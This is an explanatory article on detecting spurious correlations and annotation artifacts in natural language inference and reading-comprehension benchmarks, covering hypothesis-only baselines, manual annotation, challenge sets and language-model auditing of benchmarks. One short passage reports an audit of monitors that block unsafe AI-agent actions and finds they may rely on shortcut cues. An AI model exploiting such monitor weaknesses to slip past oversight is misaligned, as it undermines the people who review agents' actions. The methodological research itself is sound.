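# Methods for detecting spurious correlations in reading-comprehension and natural language inference benchmarks

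## What a spurious correlation in a language benchmark is, and how the detection methods are classified

Researchers use natural language inference and reading comprehension tasks to test how well computer programs understand written text. Both tasks have large public benchmarks, which are collections of items with known correct answers, one part for training a model and another for testing it. In the late 2010s, researchers found that models could answer many of these items without doing the task, because the people who wrote the items had left patterns that reveal the answer. Such a pattern is a spurious correlation, a link between input and correct answer that holds in one dataset because of how it was built rather than because the task requires it. The feature linked to the answer, often a single word, is called a cue. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on cues instead of the ability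 that the benchmark is meant to test.

### The two tasks and their main datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), also known as recognizing textual entailment, a program reads a premise and a hypothesis, each a sentence, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport" have the label "entailment".

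That item comes from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,152 sentence pairs built on photo captions and introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) later introduced MultiNLI (MNLI), whose 433,000 pairs cover ten genres, from government reports to telephone calls.

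In reading comprehension, a program answers a question about a given passage by marking a span of the text, choosing an option or writing an answer. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) contains 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a span of the passage. For example, one passage explains that precipitation falls under gravity, and the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

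Most of what researchers know about cues comes from three datasets: MNLI, SQuAD and SNLI. *A survey of methods for revealing and overcoming weaknesses* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2022) covers 121 papers on the subject, of which 43 used or investigated MNLI, 32 SQuAD and 29 SNLI.

### How the writing of SNLI left patterns

Bowman and colleagues hired about 2,500 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possible) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false). Since every worker had to write all three kinds, the three labels are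 almost equally common. The majority baseline, which is the score of a program that always gives the most frequent label, is therefore about a third.

The worker knew the label first and then looked for a sentence to fit it. Someone who does this many times, for a fee per item, falls into habits that differ by label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) identified several of them in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral, they added a purpose or a detail that the caption neither supports nor excludes. For contradiction, they negated something or mentioned an activity, such as sleeping, that conflicts with almost anything a photo shows. "Cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos have dogs in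 them. Gururangan and colleagues called these patterns annotation artifacts.

They suspected that the printed example had primed the workers, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. This is plausible for those words, though they ran no experiment with different instructions. But priming cannot explain all the correlations. The example of a false caption contains no negation, yet negation words mark contradiction in SNLI and also in MNLI, where the workers saw other prompts and examples. Negation words are common in contradictions because negating the premise is the easiest way to contradict it.

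SQuAD's workers read a paragraph, asked up to five questions about it and highlighted the answers. To discourage them from copying the passage's wording, Rajpurkar and colleagues told them to use their own words and disabled copy and paste. Some questions still reused the wording. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) quotes a SQuAD question on geology that begins "Finding what helps to determine", about a passage with a sentence that begins "Finding the key bed". A program can find the answer, "the key bed", by matching the words of the question to that sentence, without any information about what a key bed is.

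### Why an ordinary test set does not reveal them

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to hold back part of the data and score the model only on that part. Bowman and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for development and 10,000 for testing, and they kept each original caption in only one of the parts, so that a model could not profit from memorizing premises. This does nothing about cues. The same workers wrote the test items under the same instructions, so for a cue *a* and a label *y*

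P(*y* | *a*) in the training data ≈ P(*y* | *a*) in the test data.

If relying on *a* helps a model in training, it also helps on the test. A high score can therefore come from a model that understands the sentences or, to the extent that the cues predict the answers, from one that relies on the cues.

Checking the labels does not reveal spurious correlations either, because the skew is in the sample as a whole. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five judgments agreed in 98% of cases. But as Gururangan and colleagues pointed out, artifacts do not make any single item wrong.

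Spurious correlations mostly persist even when the subject matter changes. Williams and colleagues kept five of MNLI's ten genres out of the training data and used them for a "mismatched" test set. Its premises come from unfamiliar sources, but workers still had to write one true, one possible and one false hypothesis for each premise. A classifier given only the hypothesis scored 53.9% on the familiar genres and 52.3% on the unfamiliar ones, against a majority baseline of about 35%.

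In SNLI and MNLI, the word "no" appears far more often in contradicting hypotheses than in others, so a model can gain accuracy by answering "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "no". Schlegel and colleagues give a counterexample to this rule: "No cats are in the room" entails "No cats are under the bed" (assuming that the bed is in the room). They describe the correlation as one with "no" in the premise, whereas Gururangan and colleagues measured it in hypotheses, but the example has the word in both. A random sample of SNLI contains few pairs like this one because few workers had a reason to write them, so testing on such a sample rarely exposes the rule's failure. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the strongest signs of contradiction for a model that sees only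 SNLI hypotheses.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

The correlation between negation and contradiction is arguably not spurious, since denying a statement is the normal way to contradict it. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, treat "not" as a disputed case for this reason, and show that the field uses at least three definitions of a spurious correlation. The first covers correlations with no apparent reason, such as the one between "cat" and contradiction. The second covers correlations that fail to carry over to new data. The third and strictest covers every correlation between a single word and a label.

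The strict view comes from *Competency Problems* (2021), which assumes that in language understanding no single feature should carry information about the label on its own. For NLI this means P(*y* | *w*) = 1/3 for every word *w* and every label *y*. Anyone can check this condition by counting, but almost every word in almost every dataset violates it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) used a toy grammar to show that a word can correlate with the label even though changing the word would never change the label, and that the label can depend on a word that shows no correlation with it. Counting alone therefore cannot identify the harmful correlations, and Eisenstein concludes that this requires knowledge of the domain. Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that removing all such correlations is desirable, because when a text leaves things out, readers need default assumptions,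 such as that people are usually happy to get a present.

*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) offers a more workable definition, in which a feature is an artifact if it correlates with the label in the collected data but would not in a sample from the task's true distribution. This needs loosening slightly for "no", which would probably correlate somewhat with contradiction in any sample. Only the excess correlation that the workers' habits added is spurious. Nobody can draw a sample from the true distribution, so calling a correlation spurious always rests partly on an argument about how the data was produced, backed by counterexamples like the one with the cats.

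### Three claims that need different evidence

In SNLI, the word "no" predicts the contradiction label, but this correlation alone doesn't show that any model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that many datasets contain artifacts, that supervised models exploit them, and that artifacts inflate the models' scores. They called the third conclusion a corollary of the other two, but it does not follow quite so easily, and each conclusion needs its own evidence.

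**The cue exists.** Showing this takes only the data: one shows that labels are distributed differently among items with the feature than among items without it, and then argues that the task does not require the difference. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that in MNLI, the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high for pairs with the word "never" as for pairs without it. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of medical exam questions with images, notes that a flagged cue is present, but that its presence does not prove that a model uses it or that the item is invalid.

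**A given model uses the cue.** Here one has to intervene. Ravuru and Srivastava rewrote sentence pairs so that the cue disappeared while the correct label stayed the same, and measured how far the model's probability for the associated label fell:

Δ*p* = *p*(*y* | rewritten pair) − *p*(*y* | original pair).

If Δ*p* is reliably below zero on average, the model relied on the cue. Two older language models, BERT and its successor RoBERTa, were tested after being trained on MNLI. BERT used nine of ten candidate cues and RoBERTa used six, and the contradiction cues that BERT used did not affect RoBERTa. Because both models were trained on the same data, counting words in MNLI could not have revealed the difference.

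If an intervention changes the model's decision, this is evidence of a spurious correlation only if the edit leaves the correct answer unchanged. Deleting "not" from a sentence, for example, usually changes the correct answer, so the model's answer should change too. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026), which audits programs that block unsafe actions by AI agents, states this condition and adds that an unchanged decision does not prove that the model ignores the cue, because a second, redundant feature may have produced the same decision.

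**The use of the cue inflates the score.** Testing this claim requires comparing the model's score with the score it would get on equally hard items where the cue was no help. This is a separate question because using a cue can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of test hypotheses contain a certain word and that the word points to the right label 80% of the time. A model that would otherwise guess among three labels on these items gains 0.05 × (0.80 − 0.33), or about 2.3 points of overall accuracy, by trusting the word. A model that could have answered 90% of them correctly by reading both sentences loses half a point. Gururangan and colleagues noted that even the words most strongly associated with a label in SNLI and MNLI are not very frequent, so large inflation has to come from many cues together.

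A recent case outside the two tasks shows why the three claims need separate evidence. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks in which a language model, acting as judge, reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and names the step that caused the failure. In one set of 311 runs, the benchmark's makers had inserted the errors in a way that left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so the rule "pick the last step with reasoning" is right 99.7% of the time. Yet GPT-4.1, which had no training on the benchmark's labels, scored only 58.8%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, which moved the cue and left the error in place, GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Smaller models fine-tuned on the labels scored 99.7% or more before the change and lost between 31 and 99 points after it. A word classifier that had no access to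 the cue lost 9 points on the same texts, so the added text by itself explains a drop of at most about that size. All three claims hold for the fine-tuned models, but for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 there is good evidence only for the first.

Matching scores are also weak evidence that two systems work the same way. On a second benchmark, Xu and Gao found that GPT-4.1 and a classifier that sees one step at a time each got 82 of 163 failures right. Only 36 of these were the same failures, and GPT-4.1 solved 46 of the 81 that the classifier missed.

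Studies from 2018 to 2020 mostly tested models that had trained on the benchmark's own training data, including its cues. Current models usually answer from a prompt. The cues documented in those studies are still in the datasets, but researchers have to test again whether a newer model uses them.

### How surveys sort the methods

The most complete classification covers both tasks. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) sorted 69 papers, and the 2022 survey extended the collection to 121, including 57 on NLI and 50 on reading comprehension. The search ended in October 2020, so the survey describes the field before chatbots. It groups methods by whether they examine the data, examine the trained model, or repair the problem.

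Methods that investigate data come in three families:

- *Partial baselines* train a model on incomplete input, such as the hypothesis alone, and compare it with guessing. Schlegel and colleagues also put here the removal or shuffling of words, and models whose design prevents them from combining information across sentences.
- *Heuristics and correlations* measure which words or patterns go with which label.
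- *Manual analyses* have people read items and record what each one requires.

Partial-input baselines count as a study of data, even though they involve training a model, because the model is used only to measure the dataset. If it predicts labels better than guessing without seeing the premise, the hypotheses must contain cues to the label, whether or not other models use them.

Methods that investigate models test a trained model on new items. *Challenge sets* concentrate on one phenomenon, such as negation or word meaning. *Adversarial evaluation* uses items designed to make models fail while people still succeed. Methods that improve models either change the training data, by adding counterexamples or removing items with strong cues, or change the architecture and the training procedure. These methods also detect spurious correlations indirectly, because a fix aimed at one cue tests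 whether that cue caused the problem. None of the surveyed methods from before 2018 aim to improve models, but 51% of those from 2020 do.

Ho and colleagues cover only reading comprehension and sort measuring methods into four groups. Two closely match the scheme above. Their "artifact-based models" are partial baselines, and their "language understanding skills evaluation" serves the same purpose as challenge sets. One such test gives the context "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor." and asks who is not an actor. The model answered "Mark". Their adversarial group is broader because it also includes edits that change the correct answer. The fourth group, which has no counterpart in Schlegel and colleagues' scheme, checks the intermediate steps of multi-step questions, for example by asking each sub-question separately. Some models answered the full question correctly but got its sub-questions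 wrong.

Ho and colleagues have no group for correlations between words and answers, which makes sense because reading-comprehension answers have no fixed labels to count words against. An NLI item has one of three labels, and "contradiction" means the same thing in every item, so one can count how often each word occurs with it. A SQuAD answer is a span of one particular passage. A passage of 120 words contains 7,260 possible spans, and the fact that one answer runs from word 14 to word 16 has no bearing on the next question. Multiple choice has the same problem, since "option B" has no fixed meaning. That leaves coarse cues, such as the position of the answer or the overlap in wording between question and passage. Consistent with this, only 4 of the 18 correlation methods in the 2022 survey concern reading comprehension, compared with 7 of the 9 manual analyses.

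### Stress tests, challenge sets and adversarial items

The names for the test sets are inconsistent. Schlegel and colleagues used "stress-test" in 2020 and "challenge set" in 2022 for the same thing, and they remark that other authors use "challenge set" and "adversarial" interchangeably. Experts build contrast sets by editing items slightly so that their correct answers change. Schlegel and colleagues list contrast sets among the challenge sets in their survey, while Ho and colleagues list them among the adversarial methods in theirs.

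Stress tests, adversarial evaluations and heuristic probes are best distinguished by the starting point for their construction. A *stress test*, or challenge set, starts from a linguistic or reasoning phenomenon, without reference to a particular model. An *adversarial evaluation* starts from model failures, using items that someone wrote or selected because models, but not people, get them wrong. A probe against a *heuristic*, meaning a shortcut stated as an explicit rule, starts from the suspected rule and tests items on which the rule gives the wrong answer. Schlegel and colleagues count such probes as adversarial, but the probes address a narrower question and their results are easier to interpret.

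All of these tests differ from the training data in more than the cue, a difference called a distribution shift. A model can score lower because the cue is missing or because the kind of text is unfamiliar, which is why the last column of the table is worded more cautiously than the names of some families.

| Family | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual analysis | A sample of items and a list of skills or cue types | Share of items of each type | The cue exists |
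| Partial-input baseline | Items without the premise, passage or question | Accuracy compared with the majority baseline | The cue exists |
| Input ablation | Items with words or sentences removed or reordered | Accuracy that survives | The cue exists, if the model trains on the altered items; the model may use it, if only the test items change |
| Correlation measures | Words or other features, with the correct labels | Strength of each link and share of items affected | The cue exists |
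| Probe against a heuristic | Items on which a stated rule gives the wrong answer | Accuracy where the rule fails and where it works | The model uses the cue |
| Stress test | Items built around one phenomenon | Accuracy for that phenomenon | A missing ability; use of a cue only indirectly |
| Adversarial evaluation | Items made or chosen to defeat models | Drop from the original score | Use of a cue and inflation, if the shift is small |
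| Debiasing | Changed training data or training procedure | Scores on the original test and on one where the cue fails | Use of a cue and inflation |

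## Reading and annotating items by hand

Researchers can look for cues without training a model by reading a sample of a benchmark's items and noting what it takes to answer each one. Their findings depend on which items they read. In an error analysis, they read items that a model got wrong, while in a data analysis they read a random sample of all items.

Error analysis is poorly suited to finding shortcuts because it covers only the items a model gets wrong. If a model answers "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "no", and that label is correct, nobody reads the item. An error analysis can therefore reveal a shortcut when it causes wrong answers, but not how many correct answers came from the same shortcut. Error analysis does help developers improve a model, and Naik and colleagues used it to choose the phenomena for their NLI stress tests.

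### Sampling, labelling and counting

To analyze a dataset, researchers first draw a random sample from the test set, or from a part of the dataset collected in the same way. They then write a set of categories, with a definition and examples for each and a rule for items that fit more than one. Two people label the same items independently, and the researchers measure the agreement between the two sets of labels.

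Raw agreement can mislead when a category is rare. If 7% of the items have a flaw and the second reader never marks one, the two readers still agree on 93% of the items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each reader had assigned labels at random, at their own rate. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. In the example, *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.93, so κ is 0.

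The last step is to report each proportion with an interval. If 12 of 100 items are flawed, the Wilson formula gives the 95% interval as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.12, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval is (0.139 ± 0.067)/1.038, or roughly 7% to 20%. Reading 400 items and finding the same proportion would narrow it to between 9% and 16%. The interval accounts only for sampling error and assumes that the readers judged every item correctly.

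Small samples are least reliable for detecting rare cues. If a cue appears in 1% of items, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it, and a sample of 50 has a 61% chance. Even if the cue appears once, a reader cannot identify a correlation from a single item.

### News articles with a missing name

*A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) is an early example of data analysis. Researchers at DeepMind had built the dataset automatically from news articles and their bullet-point summaries. Each item pairs an article with one bullet point that has a name removed, and the model has to pick the missing name from the roughly 26 names in the article. Software had replaced every name with a numbered marker to keep models from relying on general knowledge.

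Chen and colleagues drew 100 CNN items at random and put each into the first of six categories that fitted. They also counted how many items in each category their two systems answered correctly. The systems were a neural network and a classifier with hand-designed features, such as how often a name occurs in the article.

| Category | Items | Classifier correct | Neural network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
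| Exact match: the words around the gap also surround a name in the article | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Paraphrase: one sentence rephrases the question | 41 | 32 | 39 |
| Partial clue: some words or concepts overlap | 19 | 14 | 17 |
| Several sentences needed | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Error by the software that links mentions of a name | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ambiguous or very hard, even for people | 17 | 2 | 1 |

In 54 of the 100 items, a single sentence gives the answer in the same or equivalent words. Only two require combining sentences, although the dataset was supposed to test understanding of whole articles.

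Reading only the errors would have given a different picture. The neural network got 26 items wrong, and 21 of these were among the 25 that Chen and colleagues considered unanswerable or too hard for people. Someone reading them would have correctly concluded that the data was noisy, but would not have seen any of the 13 exact matches, because the network answered them all correctly.

Chen and colleagues inferred from the 25 bad items that no model was likely to score much above 75%. Their sample is too small to set the ceiling that precisely, since the 95% interval for 25 in 100 runs from 18% to 34%. They also did not report how often readers agreed. The classifier got 6 of the 25 right, compared with about one expected from picking names at random. Either some of these items were easier than they looked, or features such as a name's frequency predict the answer even when the text does not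 settle it. The second explanation would mean that the dataset contains a cue, but six items are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Which skills a question requires

*Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Kido and colleagues, 2017) recorded the skills a reader needs, using a scheme of 13 that includes working out what a pronoun refers to, following cause and effect, and drawing on general knowledge. The scheme refines an earlier list of ten. *Prerequisite Skills for Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara and colleagues, 2017) used skill annotation to compare four systems on each skill in MCTest, a set of questions about short children's stories.

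For the larger study, four annotators labelled 100 questions from each of six datasets. They saw the passage, question and answer together, selected the sentences needed to answer the question, and ticked every skill involved. They could also mark a question as "nonsense" if nobody could answer it.

In SQuAD, 27% of the questions required none of the 13 skills and another 33% required only one. One passage defines baptized members as "those who have been baptized as an infant or child" but have not since professed their own faith. The question repeats this definition almost word for word and asks what such members are called. A simpler-looking MCTest question requires more of the reader. In the story, Sara wants to play on a baseball team, her father gives her a bat, and they go to the park to practice. The question asks why she was practicing, so the reader has to link several sentences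 and infer a motive.

SQuAD's passages are at a university student's reading level and MCTest's are at that of a child of about nine, yet MCTest's questions required more skills on average (1.56 versus 1.28). Across all six datasets, reading level and number of skills had a correlation of only 0.34. Difficult text can therefore make a benchmark look more demanding than it is.

If a question requires none of the listed skills, a program could answer it by matching words, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the program can do more than that. The question may just be easy, though, so it does not prove that the dataset has a spurious correlation. The counts also leave out the work of finding the right sentence, because the annotators already knew the answer.

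The annotators agreed on 90.1% of the labels for 62 questions, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. The average question required about two of the 13 skills, so if the figure counts every skill separately, annotators who picked skills at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The actual annotators also disagreed about which questions were "nonsense", because they could answer some from general knowledge without the passage. Questions marked as nonsense made up 3% of the SQuAD sample, 14% of MS MARCO, which takes its questions from a search engine, and 27% of Who-did-What, whose makers generated the questions automatically from news articles.

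### Wrong answers in the answer key

Reading items by hand also shows whether the benchmark's own ("gold") answers are right. Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020) checked this in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, where they also labelled each item's answer type, reasoning, background knowledge and linguistic features. They took 50 items from each of six datasets, leaving out SQuAD because models already outscored people on it. The first author labelled all 300 items and the second author labelled a fifth of them. Their agreement was an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect) and ranged from 0.73 to 0.88 by dataset.

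An answer counted as "wrong" if it was false and the passage contained the correct one. "Debatable" mostly meant that the passage offered several plausible answers or a more specific one.

| Dataset | Wrong | Debatable |
|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO (search queries with web passages) | 12% | 34% |
| NewsQA (questions on news articles) | 10% | 32% |
| MultiRC (multiple choice, several sentences needed) | 10% | 28% |
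| HotpotQA (questions that combine Wikipedia passages) | 2% | 24% |
| DROP (questions that need arithmetic) | 0% | 10% |
| ReCoRd (news articles with a missing name) | 0% | 8% |

The HotpotQA figure for debatable answers, 12 of 50 items (24%), comes from the paper's detailed counts, but its text gives 16%. All of these figures are rough because they are based on only 50 items per dataset. For example, the interval for MS MARCO's 12% runs from 6% to 24%.

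Schlegel and colleagues concluded that agreement among crowd workers does not guarantee a correct answer. One question asks how long to cook six pounds of pork. It is marked unanswerable, but the passage recommends 25 minutes per pound, which makes 150 minutes. Five of the six wrong answers in MS MARCO were answerable questions marked unanswerable. Another question asks where a person died in a storm, and the expected answer is "Arkansas", although the passage names the county. In a later survey, Schlegel and colleagues also cite Pugaliya and colleagues (2019) on factually wrong annotations.

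Wrong answers in the key lower the score of a model that reads correctly, whereas cues raise the score of one that does not. A model that scores higher than the share of correct answers in the key has probably learned patterns in the mistakes or seen the test items before.

### Queries over the whole dataset

Published error analyses tend to be small. The ten that Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) reviewed in *Errudite* each covered 50 to 200 errors, often less than 5% of the model's total. The categories were also vague. When Wu and colleagues gave researchers the same description of an error type from a published analysis and asked them to reproduce the group of errors, their groups ranged from 13.8% to 45.2% of all errors.

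Errudite is a program that lets a researcher replace a description such as "long questions" with an exact query such as "more than 20 words". The program applies the query to every item, including those that the model got right. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this with BiDAF, a neural network from 2016, on SQuAD. Four of the ten participants in their user study suspected that BiDAF identified the type of answer a question called for, such as a person, but made errors when the passage contained other names of the same type.

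A query found 192 errors that fitted this description, or 5.7% of the total. This is weaker support for the suspicion than it seems, because distractors made little difference to BiDAF's accuracy on average. BiDAF was right on 80% of all questions whose answer was a name, date or similar entity, and on 79% of those where the passage also contained a distractor, meaning another entity of the same type. A comparison with entity questions that have no distractor would have been more informative, since the 80% includes the questions with distractors.

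Wu and colleagues then tested whether distractors had caused the 192 errors by replacing each distractor that BiDAF had chosen with a meaningless "#". The model switched to the correct answer in 48% of cases, switched to another wrong answer in 29%, and still chose the same position in 23%. Removing the distractor therefore corrected at most about half of the errors that a reader would have blamed on it. Even this may overstate the effect, because deleting a model's first choice can lead it to the correct answer whatever caused the mistake. Running the same edit on errors with a different type of wrong answer would show how much of the 48% comes from deleting the first choice.

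The same tool can search for shortcuts, but only ones the researcher has already thought of. For example, its query language can measure how many of a question's words recur in the sentence containing the answer, so the researcher can compare accuracy on questions with high and low overlap.

### Language models as readers

Language models can read far more items than people can, so recent audits give them part of the work and check their judgments against people's. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to search 12 multiple-choice benchmarks for three flaws: items that appear online, items whose answers a model can guess from the options alone, and violations of 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. Most of these benchmarks test knowledge or common sense rather than reading comprehension.

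To find shortcuts, BenchMarker shows three models only the options and asks them to choose an answer and guess the question. If they choose correctly but guess a different question, BenchMarker flags the item. If the guess matches, Balepur and colleagues regard the success as legitimate, because the model has in effect answered the intended question. From the options alone, models answered 83% of the items in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, but BenchMarker flagged only 6%. Arguably, though, an item whose question is predictable from its options still does not test whether a model reads the question.

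| Flaw | Best judge's agreement with people (κ) | Accuracy | False alarms among flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessable from the options | 0.61 | 82% | about 25% |
| Violation of a writing rule | 0.53 | 82% | about 35% |
| Item appears online | 0.44 | 71% | 14% |

Readers can calculate the share of false alarms for the first two flaws from the published accuracy and F1 scores. For the third, Balepur and colleagues report a precision of 86%, and most of the judge's mistakes were flawed items it missed. On exam questions written for students, the best language model on its own reached a κ of only 0.33 for writing errors. For shortcuts, the human annotators checked whether the guessed question matched the real one but not whether the model had relied on a cue, so the κ of 0.61 validates only one step of the method.

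The flagged shortcuts did not inflate scores overall. On average across the 12 benchmarks, ten models answered 73% of the flagged items and 77% of the others correctly, and removing the flagged items left the models' ranking unchanged. The flagged items may be harder in other ways, so the shortcuts could still have inflated scores on particular items.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, mostly for current chatbots and agents. The auditor reads each task's instructions, files and grading rules. It reported major problems, such as a wrong answer key or contradictory instructions, in 25.7% of the tasks. People who reviewed 56 of these findings fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Between a tenth and a quarter of the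 reports were therefore false alarms, depending on whether partly confirmed findings count, and the true share of badly flawed tasks may be closer to a fifth, not counting flaws the auditor missed. Of 21 problems that the makers of one benchmark had fixed independently, the auditor fully identified 14.

Human reviewers miss problems too. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit a benchmark of scientific programming tasks that had been through several rounds of expert review. They found 12 defects, and the benchmark's creators confirmed all of them. In one, the instructions named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. Tu and colleagues still leave the final decision on each finding to an expert.

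### Patterns that no single item shows

Close reading can fail to reveal a shortcut even within one item. One HotpotQA question asks for the 2010 population of a city identified only as lying 2.1 miles southwest of Marietta Air Force Station. A human reader would look up the station, learn that it lies northeast of Smyrna, Georgia, find Smyrna's population, and label the item as two-step spatial reasoning. But only one of the ten passages that come with the question has a sentence containing both "2010" and "population", and that sentence contains the answer, so a program can find it without first identifying the city.

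Schlegel and colleagues added a small statistical test to their annotation. They gave a simple classifier five features of each sentence, such as its position and how many words it shares with the question, and had it predict which sentences contain the evidence for the answer. It scored an F1 of 0.66 on DROP, 0.40 on MultiRC and 0.26 on HotpotQA. The HotpotQA score was significantly better than guessing, even though the passages added as distractors share many words with the question.

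The annotators also looked for wording that would defeat such matching. Their example was a passage in which a player scores a 42-yard touchdown and "almost" scores a 50-yard one, with a question about the longest touchdown. Apart from a few negations, they found no such wording in the 300 items. They checked only 50 items per dataset, so up to about 6% of a dataset's items could still contain such wording.

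Other cues appear only when many items are compared. According to the survey by Schlegel and colleagues, the most frequent answer to "How many…" questions in one popular numerical reasoning dataset is "2". As with the word "no" in SNLI, a reader who checks the items one by one has no reason to object. People do notice some cues, such as the difference in style between the right and wrong endings in ROCStories, where a program chooses the more plausible ending to a story and both endings are shown together. A language model that audits one item at a time can't detect patterns across items any more than a person can.

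## Models that see only part of each item

A classifier trained on thousands of labeled items can detect patterns that appear only across many items. Researchers use this ability in partial-input baselines, where they withhold the premise, the passage or the question and measure how well a classifier predicts the answer from the rest.

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure. Researchers choose which part of each item to keep, reduce every training and test item to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training items, and score it on the reduced test items. They then compare the score with the majority baseline and with the score of a similar model given the full input, to see how much the missing part adds.

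Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, object to training a model on full items and hiding the premise only during the test. Such a model has never seen an item without a premise, so its answers could be a reaction to the unfamiliar format, which makes them hard to interpret.

### Hypotheses without premises

Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences. Given only the hypotheses, it labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MNLI's "matched" test set, which covers the same genres as the training data, it scored 53.9% against a baseline of 35.4%.

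They concluded that annotation artifacts suffice to classify two thirds of SNLI and more than half of MNLI. This overstates the case, because guessing alone gets about a third of the items right. Suppose that the classifier knows the label for a share *k* of the items and guesses the rest at the majority rate *m*. Its accuracy is then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*m*, so

*k* = (*a* − *m*) / (1 − *m*)

This gives about 50% for SNLI and 29% for MNLI. These figures are rough because a real classifier's confidence varies by degree from item to item, rather than being either complete or at chance level.

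The score also depends on the classifier, so it is a lower bound on how much the visible part of each item reveals. Feng and colleagues reached 70.1% on SNLI hypotheses with BERT, a much more powerful model than fastText, so individual words and word pairs seem to carry most of SNLI's cues. On MNLI, Elazar and colleagues reached 61.7% with a large version of the language model T5, nearly eight points more than fastText. MNLI's cues are apparently subtler, and a simple classifier misses more of them. A newer architecture doesn't guarantee a higher score. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained a small neural network called ELECTRA-Small on SNLI hypotheses and got 61.6%, less than fastText.

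Román Jaimes argues that the hypothesis-only score should replace the majority baseline, and that any accuracy between 33.3% and 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. The first point is reasonable, but the second does not follow, because a model that reads both sentences will also answer many of the items with cues correctly, and its total score does not show whether it relied on the cues.

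Schlegel and colleagues note that a partial-input model's score does not identify the cues the model uses. To find them, researchers measure how strongly each word is associated with each label, for example by pointwise mutual information, or remove one class of words at a time.

### Easy and Hard items

To see how much the cues affect full-input models, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. Items that fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone formed the Easy subset, and the rest the Hard subset. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time on complete premise-hypothesis pairs and scored them on both subsets.

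| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, Easy | MNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The strongest model, DIIN, scores more than 20 points lower on the Hard part of SNLI than on the Easy part. Gururangan and colleagues conclude mainly from this gap that artifacts inflate scores. DIIN's overall score probably does overstate its ability, but the gap is not a reliable measure of how much.

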